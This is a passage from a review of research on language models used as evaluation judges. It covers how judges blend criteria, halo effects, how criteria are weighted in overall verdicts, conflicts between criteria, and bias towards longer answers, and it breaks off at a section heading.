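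Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ran both checks on newer judges for a single criterion, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Seven judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of edits that should not have affected it, but changed it for only 31.9% of edits that human annotators agreed should change it. They were also about 12 percentage points better at catching claims that covered too many situations than claims stated too confidently. So besides mixing criteria together, a judge can respond unevenly to different parts of one criterion.

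In Hu and colleagues' test, GPT-4 responded to intended changes better than GPT-3.5 did, but had more spillover, especially from grammatical errors and contradictions. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically for evaluation, did worst on both and largely failed to distinguish the criteria. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how much spillover a current judge would have. But GPT-4's result suggests that a stronger model won't necessarily have less.

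### What fuller descriptions changed

Hu and colleagues described each criterion at five levels of detail. For fluency, the shortest description defines it only as whether the text is fluent. A simplified version mentions grammar and good writing, and the default version gives the researchers' standard definition. The detailed version lists problems such as misspellings, repetition and missing words, and the last version describes what deserves each score from 1 to 5.

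GPT-3.5 gave similar results with all five, probably because it relied mainly on the criterion's name. Fuller descriptions made the intended falls in score somewhat larger and the scores for different criteria less alike, but they did not consistently reduce the unintended falls. They helped most with unfamiliar names such as "non-hallucination". Similarly, Murugadoss and colleagues found that describing a criterion added little to naming it for GPT-4 Turbo.

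Even when the criterion was left blank, grammatical errors and contradictions lowered the scores in much the same way. The model apparently penalised these faults whatever it was supposed to assess. Telling it to consider only the given criterion produced small, unstable improvements. Having it list the relevant faults before scoring, check its own answer, or read the definitions of the other criteria didn't reliably solve the problem either.

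In the main test, the judge scored one criterion at a time, so the spillover did not come from other criteria in the prompt. Listing criteria together may add to the spillover. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes judges giving similar scores across criteria even when a text is objectively weaker on some of them. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes judgements on one item changing with which other items are listed with it.

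### The halo effect in essay scoring

Human raters also let their impression of a response on one criterion affect their scores on others. Because of this halo effect, an AI judge that mixes criteria may be no worse than the people it replaces. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared AI judges with human raters in a preregistered study, with hypotheses and methods fixed before data collection.

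Twelve judges, including Claude, Llama and Qwen models, scored 977 Portuguese essays on five skills. To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the rater's severity and the skill's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If the model predicts 120 out of 200 for every skill and a rater gives 160 for all five, every residual is +40. When a rater's residuals often rise or fall together across the skills, Sunkavalli treats that correlation as halo.

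The judges' average halo was 0.264. Trained human raters averaged 0.148 on two sets of English essays, with values from 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The difference narrowly exceeded the preregistered margin of 0.10, but the judges and the human raters scored different essays, in different languages and on different skills.

Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the judges score the same English essays as the human raters, on the same skills, and fitted one model to all the scores. The result reversed:

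| Essay set | Range of judges' halo | Median judge | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had more halo than the more affected human rater. But the human figures had risen from at most 0.26 to at least 0.36, even though the human scores were the same. The statistical model may have caused the rise, because with 11 judges and only two people, its estimate of an essay's quality depends mostly on the judges. If a person thinks an essay is better than the judges do, that person's residuals will be positive for every skill. The measure would count this as halo even if the person had assessed each skill carefully.

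Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. The second comparison wasn't preregistered. Sunkavalli ran it after learning the first result and acknowledges that the opposite first result might not have prompted a check. The study therefore provides no good evidence that judges have more halo than trained people, but it doesn't establish that they have less.

High correlations between a judge's scores for different skills are not enough to show strong halo, because much of the correlation comes from good writers tending to have several skills. For the Portuguese essays, these correlations averaged between 0.48 and 0.79, depending on the judge. Trained raters' scores for the English essays had similar correlations, from 0.54 to 0.74.

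### Four criteria for summaries

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests two newer judges on SummEval, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters. The judges scored 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria, with a separate prompt for each criterion. SummEval also includes ratings of every summary from three experts and five crowd workers, which provide two human baselines.

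They measured how closely the scores for each pair of criteria agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha. An alpha of 1 means the two sets of scores are identical, 0 means they agree no more than by chance, and a negative value means they disagree systematically. Averaged over the six pairs of criteria, alpha was 0.05 for the experts, 0.06 for Qwen, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.45 for the crowd workers. On this measure, Qwen and Gemma separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts and far more sharply than the crowd workers.

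The judges did not separate them in the same way as the experts, however:

| Pair of criteria | Experts | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and fluency | −0.17 | 0.53 |
| Consistency and fluency | 0.43 | −0.42 |

Experts also gave similar scores for coherence and relevance, with an alpha of 0.52. Qwen's scores for consistency differed from its other scores, which were weakly related to one another. A judge can therefore separate the criteria, on average, about as much as experts do but group them differently.

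Alpha also depends on how high the scores are, so a low alpha may mean only that a judge is stricter on one criterion. Suppose a judge gives four summaries 5, 4, 5 and 4 for consistency, and 3, 2, 3 and 2 for fluency. The scores rise and fall together perfectly, as they would if one impression determined both, but alpha is −0.4 because the fluency scores are always two points lower.

Something similar probably affects the expert baseline. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of summaries, while about half received 3 or less for coherence. This difference in level alone would lower alpha between the two criteria. The study is good evidence that the criterion's name changes the score a judge gives, but weaker evidence that it changes which summaries the judge considers better. Rank correlations between the criteria would test the second claim more directly.

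On fluency, the judges put the summaries in roughly the right order but scored them too low. Their rank correlations with the experts were positive, at 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen. But their alphas, which also depend on the level of the scores, were −0.38 and −0.19, so both disagreed with the experts more than chance would produce.

The definition of fluency may be part of the reason. Haldar and colleagues' prompt prohibited formatting and capitalisation errors, but the summaries were entirely in lower case. Chehbouni and colleagues quote SummEval's instruction to human annotators, which covers only whether sentences are well written and grammatically correct. They also found that three earlier papers using SummEval each presented fluency to their judges differently, one without any definition. Some apparent confusion between criteria may therefore come from giving people and models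 different definitions under the same name.

Haldar and colleagues also examined the judges' internal activations with a tool that breaks them down into features. For each criterion, they selected features that were active more often for summaries that experts had rated highly, or for those rated poorly. When they repeated the selection on two halves of the data, the sets for the same criterion overlapped by 86% in Gemma and 83% in Qwen, compared with 62% and 40% for different criteria. This suggests that the judges represent the criteria differently, but some of the separation may come from the experts, whose ratings differ between criteria and helped determine which features the researchers selected.

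### Separate preferences for each criterion

Most of these studies score single texts rather than produce preference labels, so their results may not carry over directly. If two responses have similar spelling mistakes, the mistakes may lower both informativeness scores equally and leave the preference unchanged. If only one response has them, the preference can flip. Suppose response A deserves 4.5 for informativeness and B deserves 4.2, but misspellings lower A's score to 3.9. The informativeness label then favors B, although A is more informative.

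In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested preferences directly, using a benchmark of 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose A, B or a tie for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve judges, mostly models from 2024 and 2025, then did the same.

The table shows macro-F1 scores out of 100 when the judges assessed all five criteria in one call. For each of the three verdicts, F1 combines how often the judge was right when it gave that verdict with what share of the true cases it found. Macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores, so a judge can't score well just by giving the most common verdict. The last column shows the score for always giving the most common human verdict.

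| Criterion | Human ties | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3, 32 billion | GPT-4o-mini | Most common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 42.7% | 58.5 | 51.7 | 52.2 | 44.0 | 23.0 |
| Naturalness | 38.4% | 40.2 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 26.8 |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% | 53.2 | 49.1 | 50.6 | 28.8 | 29.4 |
| Safety | 94.6% | 46.1 | 45.3 | 40.0 | 18.6 | 39.4 |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | 49.1 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 48.1 | 22.9 |

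GPT-4o-mini judged overall quality almost as well as the strongest judges, but on truthfulness and safety it did worse than a judge that always gave the same answer. A developer who checked only its overall verdicts would miss this. Even the best judge had trouble with naturalness, which Mikhailov and colleagues defined as sounding more human.

The judges often chose a winner where people saw a tie. In Yoruba, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models agreed with people on safety only 6% of the time, because they almost always chose A or B. They could have labelled whichever response they rated better overall as "safer" too, or they could simply have tended to avoid answering "tie". A researcher would need to check whether the response a judge labels safer is usually the one it rates better overall to tell these explanations apart.

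Length influenced the judges more on some criteria than on others. On average, they chose the longer response 6.5 percentage points more often than people did for naturalness, but only 1.4 points more often for relevance. The judges therefore weren't just repeating one overall choice for every criterion, although this doesn't show that they understood each criterion correctly.

The human labels are also an imperfect baseline. One annotator labelled each pair, with a later review, so Mikhailov and colleagues could not measure agreement between annotators or separate real differences in quality from an individual annotator's halo effect. Only 225 pairs (10.2%) had one criterion favouring response A and another favouring response B. On the rest, a judge that had picked the better response overall could repeat that answer for every criterion and disagree with the annotator only on ties.

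## How the overall verdict weighs the named criteria

A judge can distinguish between its criteria and still base every overall verdict on one of them. Researchers estimate each criterion's weight by comparing the overall verdicts with the judgements on each criterion, and the estimates depend greatly on whether they study single verdicts or averages.

### Weights when the prompt names no criteria

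*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured what judges value when the prompt doesn't tell them what to look for. The researchers took about 5,200 pairs of chatbot responses that users had voted on, and asked 32 models only which response "better addresses the user's query". GPT-4-Turbo separately annotated the responses for most of the 29 properties studied, such as being friendly, harmless or free of severe errors. The researchers then fitted a weight for each property and reported it as the probability that a response wins when it is better on that property alone. A value of 50% means the property makes no difference.

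| Fewer errors of this kind | People | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest of the other 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% | 65.3% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% | 50.5% |

For severe errors, these probabilities correspond to weights of log(0.629 / 0.371) = 0.53 for people and log(0.762 / 0.238) = 1.16 for GPT-4-Turbo. People may care less about errors, or they may not notice them. The errors in the data are the ones GPT-4-Turbo found itself, with the help of its own reference answer.

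People also favoured responses that supported their stated opinions, and marked down responses that admitted limits. Admitting limits is part of honesty as Askell and colleagues defined it. Naming honesty in a prompt may therefore favour a quality that users themselves vote against.

To test the weights, Li and colleagues told chatbots to display the three properties a judge valued most. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, this raised GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50.0% to 81.9%. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, it made almost no difference (50.8%), but asking for the three least valued properties lowered the win rate to 22.1%. The benchmark's prompt differed from the one used to estimate the weights, so some of a judge's default priorities carry over between prompts. These models are now old, and current ones may have different priorities.

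### Five named criteria and one overall score

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used Arena-Hard-Auto to study prompts that name criteria. On this benchmark of 500 requests, a judge compares each chatbot's answer with one from GPT-4. They changed the prompt so that the judge gave a verdict on each of five criteria as well as an overall one. They then correlated the chatbots' scores on each criterion with their overall scores and averaged the results over four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

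| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges given a list of criteria give more weight to style and completeness and almost none to some of the others. The judges they tested are out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but newer studies are hard to interpret in the same way.

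A criterion can correlate strongly with the overall score even if the judge gives it no weight. For example, if a judge decides entirely on correctness, and the chatbots that make the fewest mistakes also write best, style will correlate almost perfectly with the overall score. The chatbots in this study ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. Including a model that does badly on most criteria raises the correlations between those criteria.

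For a second experiment in the same paper, the researchers altered the highest-scoring chatbot's responses and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. They changed one important fact in each response by hand and used GPT-4o mini to make the other alterations.

| Alteration to every response | Fall in the chatbot's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
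| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

This evidence is better because the researchers chose what to change. But the alterations differ in size. A sarcastic tone affects every sentence, while a false fact may take up only a few words of a long answer. The judge may also have failed to detect the false fact, in which case the small loss doesn't measure how much weight it gave correctness. Compression probably removed useful explanation along with padding, although GPT-4o mini had instructions to keep every factual claim. The experiment shows that naming conciseness as a criterion did not make this judge reward extreme brevity, but it can't show how many points of conciseness offset one point of correctness.

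### How much of a single verdict the criteria explain

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, returned to the same benchmark and the same five criteria, but looked at individual judgements. Their measure, schematic adherence, is how well a judge's criterion scores predict its own overall verdict. For judgement i, they fit

overall_i = β_0 + Σ β_k × score_ik + error_i

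where score_ik is the score on criterion k and β_k is the weight of that criterion. The fit is summarised by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the overall scores and their mean)

An R² of 1 means that the criterion scores fully determine the verdict, and 0 means that they don't help to predict it. The researchers also fitted a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores, and used whichever R² was higher. The last column of the table shows the remainder, 1 − R².

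| Judge | R², weighted sum | R², flexible version | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 | 87–90% |

The judges wrote all six scores in one reply, so they could already see their criterion scores when they gave the verdict. Even so, those scores left at least a quarter of the variation in the verdicts unexplained.

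Some of the unexplained part, which Feuer and colleagues treat as a failure to apply the rubric, may come from judges following their instructions. The prompt tells the judge to decide, before its final verdict, how much each criterion should count "for this particular task and knowledge domain". Suppose a judge gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and style 0.1 for code, and reverses the weights for stories. In every pair, response A is one point better on correctness and one point worse on style. The weighted sum is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for code, so A wins, and 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 for stories, so B wins. If half the requests are for code and half for stories, a regression with a single set of weights predicts a tie every time. Its R² is zero, although the judge did exactly what the prompt asked. The flexible version doesn't help, because it has no information about the type of request.

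A later paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), measures bias as the square root of the unexplained share and adds random noise to the scores to limit the effect of that bias. The method has the same problem, because it counts sensible changes in the criteria's weights from task to task as bias.

### Failed answers scored as ties

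Some of the unexplained variation could be an artefact of how scores are extracted. A program extracts the scores from each reply, and when it fails, the benchmark records a tie. It failed on 0.06% of GPT-4o mini's judgements, too few to explain that judge's 26%. For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, it failed on 13.5% of judgements in one run and 16.7% in another.

The possible effect is easy to estimate if failures are random and a tie is close to the average score. Suppose that a share f of judgements lose their criterion scores but keep their overall verdict. Then

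observed R² = (1 − f) × true R²

With f = 0.167, a judge whose verdicts followed perfectly from its criterion scores would have a measured R² of 0.83. If the criterion scores and the verdict both fail at this rate, independently of each other, the measured R² is 0.83 × 0.83, or 0.69. If they always fail together, both become ties and R² doesn't drop.

Under these assumptions, failures account for between 0 and 31 percentage points of unexplained variation, out of a total of at least 87 for the judge. The true contribution is probably near the bottom of that range, because the failure rates for DeepSeek's five criteria were almost identical in each run, which suggests that whole replies failed at once. The results for QwQ-32B without reasoning also suggest a small contribution. Its failure rate was 0.8% in one run and 5.2% in another, but about 60% of the variation was unexplained in both.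 A regression without the failed cases would show how much failures contribute, but Feuer and colleagues do not report one.

Extraction failed for 33% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety scores but only 0.1% of its correctness scores. These failures produced artificial ties, so any weight fitted to the safety scores is unreliable.

### Why averages fit almost perfectly

The two studies get such different results because the first analyses whole chatbots' scores and the second analyses single judgements. In the first, where each chatbot's score is based on hundreds of judgements, a single criterion correlates 0.999 with the overall score. In the second, all five criteria together explain as little as a tenth of the variation. When Feuer and colleagues ran their regression on the benchmark's final rankings instead of single judgements, R² rose to 0.998.

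Averaging can produce such a rise in R² without any change in the judge. Suppose the criteria explain 10% of the variation in single verdicts, half of it from differences between chatbots and half from differences between requests, and the other 90% is random. Averaging each chatbot's verdicts over 500 requests reduces the random part to 0.9 / 500 = 0.0018 and makes the part that varies between requests negligible. The differences between chatbots remain at 0.05, so R² for the averages is about 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0018), or 0.97.

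The small number of chatbots also makes a close fit easier to get. No run in the 2025 paper included more than 12, and the weighted sum has six coefficients to fit. The flexible version, which has a reported R² of 1.000, has 21 coefficients, so with one data point per chatbot it could fit any ranking perfectly.

Feuer and colleagues say the benchmark's rating system, which resembles chess's Elo ratings, hides uncertainty. It may, but averaging alone could explain much of the improvement, and averaging helps someone who only wants to rank chatbots. Random errors also average out in training, but errors that recur for a particular kind of request don't.

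The 2025 paper also reports what it calls factor collapse. In one group of chatbots, the rank correlations between scores exceeded 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, as if the judges were measuring one quality under several names. As with the earlier correlations, this may be partly because better chatbots are better at most things. The prompt may also have contributed, because it states that short answers typically score higher on correctness and, separately, on conciseness.

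A regression can't reliably separate the weights of criteria that rise and fall together, so style's correlation of 0.999 doesn't show that style mattered more than completeness.

### Agreement on qualities, disagreement on winners

Cao and colleagues avoided some of these problems in JudgeProfile by asking for each judgement in a separate call. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and had 21 judge models compare them on 87 attributes, including correctness, conciseness, warmth and harmfulness. The judges ranged from a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. For each attribute, each judge chose the response that had more of it, once with the responses in each order, which took 182.7 million calls in total. The researchers kept an attribute judgement only if it was the same in both orders.

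Pairs of judges agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose different winners, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same one. These figures leave out the two smallest judges, which picked the second response about 80% of the time. In one case, a user asked for a reminder in 30 minutes to buy milk. Response A said it had no concept of response time and offered instructions for setting an alarm, while response B promised the reminder. Ten judges preferred A and 11 preferred B. All 21 found B more direct, and the 17 that gave a consistent answer found A more open about its limitations.

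The 85.9% covers only comparisons on which both judges answered consistently. When the judges chose different winners, these made up 22% of the available comparisons. The overall verdicts were not filtered this way, because each judge gave them with the responses in only one order. Without the filter, on pairs where both judges chose a winner, they agreed on 76.5% of attribute comparisons and 76.7% of overall verdicts. Judges therefore agree more about attributes than about winners only where their judgements of the attributes are consistent.

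Agreement also varies between attributes. The table includes all 21 judges. Importance is the average size of an attribute's weight, scaled so that a typical attribute scores 1.

| Attribute | Importance | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 5.4 | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Final-answer correctness | 3.9 | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Strategy quality | 3.0 | 91.0% | 68.4% |
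| Conciseness | 1.3 | 76.9% | 76.6% |
| Factual accuracy | 1.2 | 86.9% | 64.2% |
| Verbosity | 0.8 | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Level of detail | 0.6 | 94.4% | 92.5% |

Judges who chose different winners often disagreed about which answer was correct. This is partly a selection effect, because if correctness has a large weight, two judges who disagree about it will usually choose different winners. Still, these disagreements mean that differences in weights are not the only reason for different verdicts, and on correctness they may not be the main one.

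Judges nearly always agreed on which response was more verbose, but much less often on which was more concise. They evidently don't treat conciseness as simply the opposite of verbosity. Perhaps some judges count a long answer as concise if every sentence is useful, though the study doesn't test this.

Judges can agree and still be wrong. In the reminder example, 20 of the 21 judges found response B better grounded, although it made a promise that a chatbot without a timer can't keep.

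### Do the judges really have different priorities?

Cao and colleagues fitted a set of attribute weights to each judge's own verdicts. The weights were reproducible, with split-half reliabilities of at least 0.91, but they varied more between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. To check whether this variation came from judges perceiving the attributes differently, the researchers replaced every judge's attribute judgements with the majority view and fitted the weights again. The average correlation between judges was then 0.58, and the weighted sums predicted 82.0% of the judges' verdicts, compared with 82.2% before.

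Under this shared view of the responses, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Mistral Small 24B gave its largest positive weight to formatting. A developer who sends all three models the same list of criteria is therefore adding it to quite different existing weights.

Another test gives weaker support. The researchers selected cases in which two judges had at least 20 consistent attribute judgements in common and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, and in 7.5% when the minimum was raised to 40. The stricter rule selects different pairs, but the drop suggests that some apparent differences in priorities come from qualities the judges had not clearly compared.

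In a third test, Cao and colleagues kept a judge's weights but substituted another judge's attribute judgements. This lowered the share of verdicts they could predict from 82.2% to 73.9%. Substituting the other judge's weights instead lowered it only to 79.9%. They warn that the two substitutions are not equal in size, so they can't be used to calculate how much disagreement comes from perception and how much from priorities.

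JudgeProfile also casts doubt on the worst result for schematic adherence, in which the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's criterion scores explained about a tenth of the variation in its verdicts. The same model is one of JudgeProfile's 21 judges, and there its attribute judgements predicted 82.4% of its verdicts, about the average for all judges. The studies differ in the number of qualities, the response pairs and the measure of fit, and JudgeProfile leaves out ties and unreadable verdicts. Even so, the model's verdicts can evidently be much more predictable than the earlier result suggests.

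### Setting the weights instead of naming the criteria

Cao and colleagues also tried changing the fitted weights. They kept each judge's attribute judgements but fitted new weights to the reference labels in each dataset. These labels came from people, AI models or known correct answers. They fitted the weights on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, with an increase for every judge.

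Much of the gain came from RM-Bench, where agreement rose from 65% to 94%. Its pairs always set a plain correct response against an elaborate wrong one, so the new weights could identify the right answer largely from length and formatting. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 points. On JudgeBench, which mostly tests correctness, average agreement fell by 2.35 points, and Kimi K3's fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. The test set had only 154 pairs, but a fall of that size suggests that reducing a strong judge's overall verdict to a sum of attributes loses information.

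The new weights are also specific to a dataset. Choosing the more verbose response matched 79% of the labels in Nectar, which was labelled by AI, but 27% in PPE Best-of-K, which is based on benchmark answers. A verbosity weight that improves agreement with the labels in one dataset would reduce it in the other.

The comparison most relevant to annotator prompts used four judges. For each judge and dataset, the researchers found the six attributes with the largest weights. They then compared two methods, naming these six as criteria in the prompt, and keeping the original prompt but fitting weights to the judge's separate judgements on them.

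| Judge | Original prompt | Six criteria named | Six weights fitted | All 87 weights fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 72.0% |

Naming the criteria raised agreement for all four judges, by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Setting the weights added another 1.8 to 2.8 points for three of them and nothing for the largest Qwen model. The criteria in the prompt came from the reference labels, so a developer who guesses which six qualities matter may gain less.

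The rubric did not rank its criteria. A fairer comparison would include a ranked rubric, since a ranked principle worked best in Yu and colleagues' experiment with RewardAnything. With six attributes in two orders, fitting requires 12 calls for each pair, while the rubric needs one. Fitting also needs labelled examples, although on three datasets the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels.

The rubric changed more than the weights. The researchers estimated weights from each judge's verdicts before and after adding the rubric, and compared them with the weights fitted to the reference labels. For three judges, the rubric brought the two sets closer. For the smallest Qwen model, it moved them slightly further apart, even though agreement with the labels rose by three points. For all four judges, the original attribute judgements also predicted the verdicts less well once the rubric was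 in the prompt, by 2.6 to 3.5 points. The rubric may have changed what the judges noticed, or made them combine the criteria in a way that a weighted sum doesn't capture. As a next step, the researchers suggest asking for the attribute judgements again with the rubric in the prompt, which is necessary to tell these explanations apart.

### What a fitted weight can miss

A weighted sum with fixed weights can't represent a judge that ignores style when an answer is wrong but counts it when both answers are right. Fine-tuning doesn't have this restriction. When Cao and colleagues used all 35,156 training pairs, fine-tuned versions of the three Qwen judges agreed with the reference labels 1.4 to 3.5 points more often than the reweighted versions. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting did better for all four judges, probably because it has far fewer numbers to learn.

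Overlapping attributes divide the weight between them. The list of 87 includes depth, breadth, completeness, elaboration, informativeness and level of detail. The regression penalises large weights, so if three attributes always favoured the same response, it would give each a third of their combined weight. Depth has the lowest importance of all 87, but judges may still consider it, because its near-synonyms may have most of its weight. Likewise, when a prompt lists criteria, a judge may seem to give "helpful" little weight because "complete" and "relevant" are also on the list.

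A criterion with a large weight may also rarely affect the verdict. Harmfulness has nearly seven times the weight of verbosity, but judges gave a consistent answer about which response was more harmful in only 13% of cases, compared with 65% for verbosity. Multiplying each weight by the frequency of consistent answers gives 0.68 for harmfulness and 0.52 for verbosity, so their influence across the whole collection differs much less than their weights do.

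The evidence that people behave like the judges is thin. Seven raters looked at 23 pairs and agreed on 62.1% of overall choices and 92.3% of attribute comparisons. The researchers had picked 21 of the pairs because the AI judges disagreed on them, and asked about only two or three attributes for each. In a pair about choosing a stand mixer, the raters agreed on all three attributes but split evenly on the better response. On the two control pairs, where the AI judges had not disagreed in this way, all seven raters chose the same winner but agreed on only 84.7% of the attribute comparisons. The raters also gave their overall choice first, which may have influenced their attribute comparisons.

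## Comparisons in which the criteria conflict

If one response is better on at least one criterion and no worse on any other, it wins whatever positive weights the judge gives the criteria. When each response is better on at least one criterion, the winner depends on the weights, and most annotator prompts don't specify any.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Response B briefly recommends one option. The four criteria are naming two options, mentioning cost, choosing one option and using at most 12 words. A meets the first two and B meets the last two. If the first two have weights of 0.35 each and the last two have weights of 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights reversed, B wins by the same margin, so listing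 the criteria without weights does not determine which response is preferred.

To test whether a prompt determines a winner, they calculate the lowest and highest values of the earlier weighted sum, Σ w_k d_k, over all the weights that the prompt allows. If both values are above zero, A wins, and if both are below zero, B wins. In the campus example, the sum ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so neither response wins unless someone adds a rule.

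### Judges that choose anyway

Pan and colleagues also tested whether judges decline to pick a winner when the criteria conflict. To rule out misreading of the responses, they showed the judges only a list of results on five criteria, including correctness, completeness and concision. For each criterion, the list stated whether only response A passed, only response B passed or the two were equal. The prompt allowed a judge to pick a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the criteria conflicted, the judge had to answer "underdetermined", and the prompt prohibited weights, priorities and majority votes.

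Six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, running without written reasoning, correctly judged every case without a conflict. In the 1,345 conflicts, they still named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. Many of these choices depended on the order in which the responses appeared. GLM-4-9B, the worst of the six, named a winner in 1,091 conflicts but picked the same response in both orders in only 176. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed the same when the order was reversed, and all of them favored the response that passed more criteria, even though the prompt had prohibited deciding by majority vote.

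Written reasoning almost eliminated these errors. Three models that used it broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements, although they too received only lists.

Conflicts between criteria are harder to handle in real responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, read the responses themselves under a prompt with no rule for trade-offs. In 29.8% of 400 conflicts, it didn't state the assumption its choice depended on. On another dataset, with an explicit rule in the prompt, it named a winner in 16 of 45 cases where four human raters had agreed that the criteria conflicted. It may have scored the criteria differently from the raters and so found no conflict. Xiong and colleagues found that AI judges of answers about images often missed conflicts that people saw.

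### Useful detail and padding

Detail and conciseness conflict only if the extra words are useful. In the kettle example, advice on how often to descale takes time to read but may be worth having. A paragraph that repeats the method in other words takes the same time and adds nothing, so a response without it is more concise and no worse on the other criteria.

Length alone doesn't show whether a response is padded. The annotation guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preferences, define verbosity relative to what the request calls for, so two responses of the same length can get different verbosity ratings. But a very long list usually counts as verbose even if every item is brief, so a high verbosity rating can mean either padding or a lot of useful material.

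A stricter approach is to compare a response with the shortest one that would do. For 304 simple requests, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest that is still correct, clear and sufficient. They then measured

excess length = max(0, characters in the response − characters in the minimal answer)

If the minimal answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is "Canberra", the reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has 29 excess characters. Counting excess characters this way works for questions about capitals and requests for one-line commands. People would disagree about what counts as a sufficient answer to a request about a kettle, and the researchers dropped or rewrote requests that caused such disagreements.

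Asking a model for a conciseness score may not work well. In a small test in *ConCISE* (2025), a GPT model's scores had a correlation of −0.11 with human ratings, which is indistinguishable from zero. The judge may also lack the user's request. For example, a prompt in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) asks for a conciseness score from 0 to 5 but shows only the response. A judge can detect repetition from the response alone, but not whether the user wanted eight steps or two sentences.

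### Evidence that judges prefer length

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), Saito, Wataoka and colleagues had a small chatbot write 100 answers to each of three requests, such as one for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers in both orders. It tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The researchers point out that this doesn't establish a bias, because the longer answers may have been better.

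Saito and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with people's on a public set of conversations. Both tended to prefer the longer response. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they chose the longer response, but much less often when they chose the shorter one. By their measure, this gap was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

Mistakes in the human labels could account for part of the gap. Suppose the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, and people choose wrongly in 20% of pairs, whichever response is better. They would choose the shorter response correctly in 24% of all pairs and wrongly in 14%. A perfect judge would agree with 63% of their choices of the shorter response and 90% of their choices of the longer one, a gap of 0.27 even though the judge has no bias towards length. The dataset has only one label per pair, so we can't tell from it how many labels are wrong.

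Longer answers still do better in recent work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings on one dataset and 1.66 to 3.00 places on another. The analysis compares answers to the same question and controls for position and for the model that wrote each answer. It doesn't separate length from content, and longer medical answers may well be more complete.

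### Taking length out of the win rate

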